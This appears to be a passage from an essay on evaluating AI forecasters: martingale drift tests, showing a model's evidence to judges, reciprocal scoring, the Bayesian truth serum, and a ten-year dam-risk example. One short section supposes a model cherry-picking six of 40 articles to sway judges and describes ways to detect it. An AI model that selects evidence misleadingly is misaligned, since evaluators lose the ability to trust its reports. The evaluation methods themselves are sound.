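The test can detect early when a forecast keeps moving without becoming more certain. If a model goes from 20% to 50% and back, its squared revisions add up to 0.18, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. Overreacting to news and neglecting the base rate both tend to produce excess movement, while underreaction produces too little. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement in the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events.

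One question is rarely enough to show that a forecaster revises too much. If a question starts at 20%, a rational forecaster's squared revisions should add up to 0.16 on average. Because that sum can't be negative, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 3.2 (0.16 ÷ 0.05). A model would have to move its forecast by 30 points 36 times to exceed that. For a pooled test, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a minimum total movement of 3, which takes about 19 resolved questions that start at 20%.

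Independent noise in each forecast can make a model fail. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, every revision adds about 2σ² to the excess movement. With a standard deviation of 9.4 points, as in one version of Murphy's system, ten revisions would add 0.18, more than the whole 0.16. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this noise. An evaluator can also reduce it by averaging several answers at each date.

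#### Drift during a model's reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes within a model's written reasoning. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and estimated how strongly the text favoured "yes". The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational forecaster, whose current belief doesn't predict the direction of its next change. A positive score means higher beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, which the researchers call entrenchment.

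They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about opinions, and decisions about academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so two beliefs 50 points apart would drift almost two points further apart in one step. Combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

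Random errors in the judge's reading of the model's beliefs can't explain the positive scores, because such errors push M below zero. But the judge might read cautious early text as closer to 50% than the model's real view, and firm concluding text as more extreme than that view. That would produce a positive score even if the view never changed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the model for a probability at each step.

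A drift score of zero doesn't show that a model has knowledge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls the martingale property necessary but not sufficient for fully Bayesian beliefs. For example, a model that always repeats the base rate has no drift because it never changes its forecast.

#### When a predictable direction is rational

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) warns against treating a steady rise or fall in a forecast as a mistake. Only the probability-weighted average of the possible next forecasts has to equal today's forecast. The most likely next forecast can be lower than today's, as long as there is a small chance of a large rise.

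When a question has a deadline, the forecast normally falls as time passes without the event. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, with the same risk each year. The forecast should fall to 27.5% after one quiet year and to 16% after five. The first year has a 96.5% chance of being quiet and a 3.5% chance of containing the event, which would take the forecast to 100%, so the expected forecast after one year is still 30%. If the model keeps saying 30% after five quiet years, an evaluator should ask what has raised the risk for the remaining five.

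A forecaster's revisions should also follow new evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several dates. The Brier scores of models with research tools improved by 0.071 per step when there was a lot of new evidence, but by 0.007 when there was little. An evaluator can check whether large revisions on unsettled questions coincide with new evidence, but can't tell whether they improved the forecasts until the outcomes are known.

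### Giving the evidence to independent judges

If a model has evidence that the base rate leaves out, other forecasters should be able to use it. An evaluator can test this in four steps:

1. Choose questions that will settle soon, and ask independent judges to forecast them with the base rate in front of them.
2. Give half the judges the model's evidence, after removing its forecast and phrases such as "very likely" that hint at it. Give the other half the same amount of extra time.
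3. Ask all the judges to forecast again.
4. Once the questions have settled, compare how much each group's Brier score improved.

Suppose the judges start at 20% on every question in the running example. After reading the evidence, they move halfway to the model's forecasts, so they say 35% on 250 questions and 15% on the other 750.

| Case | Judges' Brier score before | After reading the evidence |
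|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Half-informed | 0.16 | 0.1525 |
| Uninformed | 0.16 | 0.1675 |

The judges shift their forecasts just as far in all three cases, so the size of the shift doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. Their accuracy does indicate this, since reading the evidence makes their forecasts worse in the uninformed case.

Parts of this method already exist. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that encouraged participants to write explanations that improved other people's accuracy. In one version of his system, Murphy removes the running probability from the evidence summary before a model judges the next search result, so the earlier forecast doesn't influence the judgement.

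Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that someone who reads a model's reasoning can find useful information that its probabilities leave out. They trained a smaller Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for groups of related questions. When Qwen could read GPT-5.1's reasoning, the revised forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% better than the originals. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%. This isn't a clean test of disclosure, because Qwen also saw the forecasts and had learned from past outcomes.

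#### Persuasive but wrong reasons

Evidence can mislead evaluators even if every statement in it is true. A model that has read 40 articles about a company could list the six that point to bankruptcy and leave out the rest. Checking those six for errors wouldn't reveal the omission.

The evaluator can give another group of judges a random selection from all 40 articles. If these judges forecast better than those who saw the model's six, the model's selection was harmful. The evaluator can also have a second model argue for the opposite conclusion from the same articles. Judges who are equally convinced by both arguments are probably responding to the writing rather than the evidence.

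A good average can also hide serious failures. The model's evidence may improve the judges' estimates about elections but worsen their estimates about wars. The evaluator should therefore separately check the questions on which the judges changed their estimates most.

#### Knowledge that a model can't explain

Disclosure can also fail to reveal real knowledge. An experienced doctor may recognise that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and a model may have learned patterns it can't put into words.

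The biology models trained by Igoe and colleagues can forecast well without giving written reasons. The most accurate version outputs only a number, so a judge would have no reasoning to read. Of the two versions that state a probability in words, the one that wrote out its reasoning first did marginally worse after training than the one that answered immediately.

Improvement in the judges' accuracy is therefore good evidence of private knowledge, but lack of improvement is only weak evidence against it. If a model's forecasts beat the baseline on live questions but its explanations don't help the judges, the evaluator should trust the score and ignore the explanations. Until a given question is settled, however, the evaluator can check only such a model's record on other questions.

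### Scoring forecasters against each other

When there is no outcome to score a forecast against, it can be scored against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If everyone expects the others to research the question properly, each forecaster's best strategy is to research it properly too.

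Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on ten questions that would settle within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third at random. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On this main measure, reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast.

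The researchers also used the method on questions whose answers could never be checked. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or sets of policies, most of which the country would never adopt in that form.

Reciprocal scoring fails when only one forecaster is informed. Suppose an informed model is scored against a panel that knows only the base rate and says 20% every time. If the penalty is the squared distance from the panel's forecast, the model's honest forecasts of 50% and 10% get an average penalty of 0.03, while a forecaster who always says 20% gets zero. The Brier score would give the model 0.13 and the other forecaster 0.16, so reciprocal scoring reverses their ranking.

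Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a forecaster who has read an untranslated article and would do better to ignore it, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. But if each person has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 95%. An AI model's private knowledge may often be this hard to find.

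*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) judges a model's revisions against the human crowd's forecasts, and this method has the same weakness. It is reasonable if the crowd has understood the news, but a model that understands the news better will appear to have updated wrongly.

If the crowd later moves towards a forecaster's estimate, that doesn't prove the forecaster knew more. Lewis imagines ten events to which the crowd correctly gives 90% and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine happen, so the crowd moves towards the forecaster nine times out of ten, but the forecaster still has a worse Brier score, 0.098 compared with the crowd's 0.090.

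#### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives minorities a better chance. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30% of forecasters say a bank will fail, but forecasters typically predicted that only 10% would say so. Answering "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, and answering "no" earns ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted. People also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer.

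This method rewards knowledge that a minority shares, but a single informed forecaster can still lose. If one person in 100 says "yes" and the others typically predicted that 5% would, that person's answer scores ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.61. The theory behind the method also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful when one participant is an AI model with very different knowledge.

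Adding more AI models to the group may not help. If they learned from similar data, they may share the same mistakes, and these methods would reward them for agreeing.

Both methods are more useful for scoring human judges who have already read the model's evidence. That evidence is no longer private, so a judge who takes it into account can expect the others to do so too. This gives the judges a reason to work carefully on a question that won't be resolved for ten years.

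### Relying on a short-term record

A model's long record on questions that settle within months is a reason to trust its ten-year forecasts only if the same abilities matter at both horizons. Forecasting next month's inflation depends heavily on knowing the latest figures, which are much less useful for forecasting inflation in 2036.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether short-term accuracy could help people choose between long-term forecasts. Its 169 participants answered questions with deadlines as late as 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

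The most accurate short-term forecasters among the participants didn't favour any particular view of the long-term risks, so choosing forecasters by their record wouldn't have settled the disagreement. We can't tell whether they are also better at long-term forecasting, because nobody knows which long-term forecasts are right.

The tournament also shows that an overall record can hide a weakness in one subject. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the settled questions. But on four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Someone relying on superforecasters for long-term forecasts about AI would have needed to check their accuracy on AI questions separately.

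A record can also depend on one lucky assumption. In their paper on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues describe a model that forecasts American politics two years ahead, when the presidential election is a toss-up. Suppose 100 questions depend entirely on who wins. An honest forecaster gives each of them 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and gives 90% to every outcome that would follow from that win. The gambler scores 0.01 if the pick is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average, 0.41, is much worse than the honest score, but the gambler has a 50% chance of looking brilliant on 100 questions. Long-term forecasts often share an assumption, such as that there will be no major war.

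The best evidence comes from comparing slopes across forecast horizons. The evaluator groups the settled questions by how far ahead the model forecast them, then estimates the slope on the departure for each group. Suppose the log-odds version gives slopes of 0.8 at one month, 0.6 at six months and 0.4 at two years. The slope falls by 0.2 each time the horizon grows roughly fivefold, so it would be about 0.2 at ten years if the pattern continued.

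Three points are a weak basis for this projection, but a slope of 0.2 is easier to defend than assuming the one-month slope still applies. Nobody can measure a current model's ten-year slope from live forecasts, because no current model is that old. The evaluator should also use the same subject wherever possible, since the biology models' ability to rank hypotheses didn't carry over to new fields.

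### A 30% forecast for an event ten years away

Suppose a model uses the records of thousands of dams to estimate that one old dam has a 30% chance of an emergency within ten years. Among similar dams, the rate is 3%. Strengthening the dam now would cost $4 million and prevent an emergency that would cost $50 million. The work is worth doing if the chance of an emergency is above 4/50, or 8%, so it is justified under the model's estimate but not under the base rate.

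The evaluator starts by checking the base rate. Moving from 3% to 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 14. If other reasonable sets of dams have rates between 2% and 6%, the implied ratio ranges from about 21 at 2% to about 7 at 6%. Even at 6%, the model needs strong evidence.

Next, the evaluator asks for the forecast several times in different wordings and averages the answers. If the average is still close to 30%, related questions can show whether it fits with the model's other forecasts. Suppose the model gives a 25% chance that an inspection next year will find serious leakage. It gives a 75% chance of an emergency if the inspection finds leakage and 15% if it doesn't:

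0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%

The forecasts are consistent, though they may still be wrong, and they yield a prediction that the evaluator can test within a year. The model gives a 25% chance that an inspection will find serious leakage at this dam. If inspections find it in only 5% of similar dams, finding it here would favour the model's forecast over the base rate by a factor of 5. Finding none would favour the base rate by a factor of about 1.3.

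#### If the model's evidence can be checked

The evaluator then gives the model's evidence, without the forecast, to engineers who have no stake in the decision. Suppose the main evidence is a three-year rise in water pressure under the dam. The engineers confirm the readings and find similar rises in 40% of other dams that later had emergencies and 8% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. That raises the probability from 3% to 13%.

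The evidence is then enough to justify the work, whether or not anyone trusts the model. The engineers should still ask for all the dam's readings, because the model may have picked the one alarming measurement out of dozens. They also should not multiply their ratio of 5 by the model's 14, because the model has already used the same readings.

The gap between 13% and 30% depends on knowledge that the engineers can't check. The gap doesn't affect this decision, but it would if the work cost $10 million, because the threshold would then be 20%.

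#### If only the record is available

If the model can't explain its forecast, the evaluator has to decide how much of the departure from the base rate to accept based on the model's record. The table shows the probability for different slopes on the log-odds scale.

| Slope on the departure | Chance of an emergency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% |

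The work is worth doing if the slope is above about 0.39. With the projected ten-year slope of 0.2, the chance is only 5%, so the evaluator shouldn't spend $4 million yet. But if an inspection is cheap and the work can wait a few months, 5% is close enough to 8% to justify inspecting early. If the inspection finds serious leakage, the engineers will have their own evidence.

A panel of engineers can provide another estimate, and reciprocal scoring can encourage them to make it carefully. The evaluator shouldn't mark the model down for disagreeing with the panel, because the panel may not have the information behind the model's forecast.

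#### Getting an answer sooner

We would learn little by waiting ten years to see what happens at this one dam. If there were no emergency, the outcome would favour the base rate over the model by a factor of only 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4. An emergency would favour the model by a factor of 10, but by then it would be too late to prevent it.

An evaluator can get an answer much sooner from a group of similar forecasts. Suppose the model gives 100 dams a 30% chance each, and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. That implies about 3.5 emergencies in the first year, compared with 0.3 under the base rate. A first year without emergencies would have a 2.8% chance if the model is right and a 74% chance if the base rate is right, so it would favour the base rate by a factor of 26. The calculation assumes the dams are independent, so the evaluator should choose dams on different rivers, where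 a single flood can't cause most of the emergencies.
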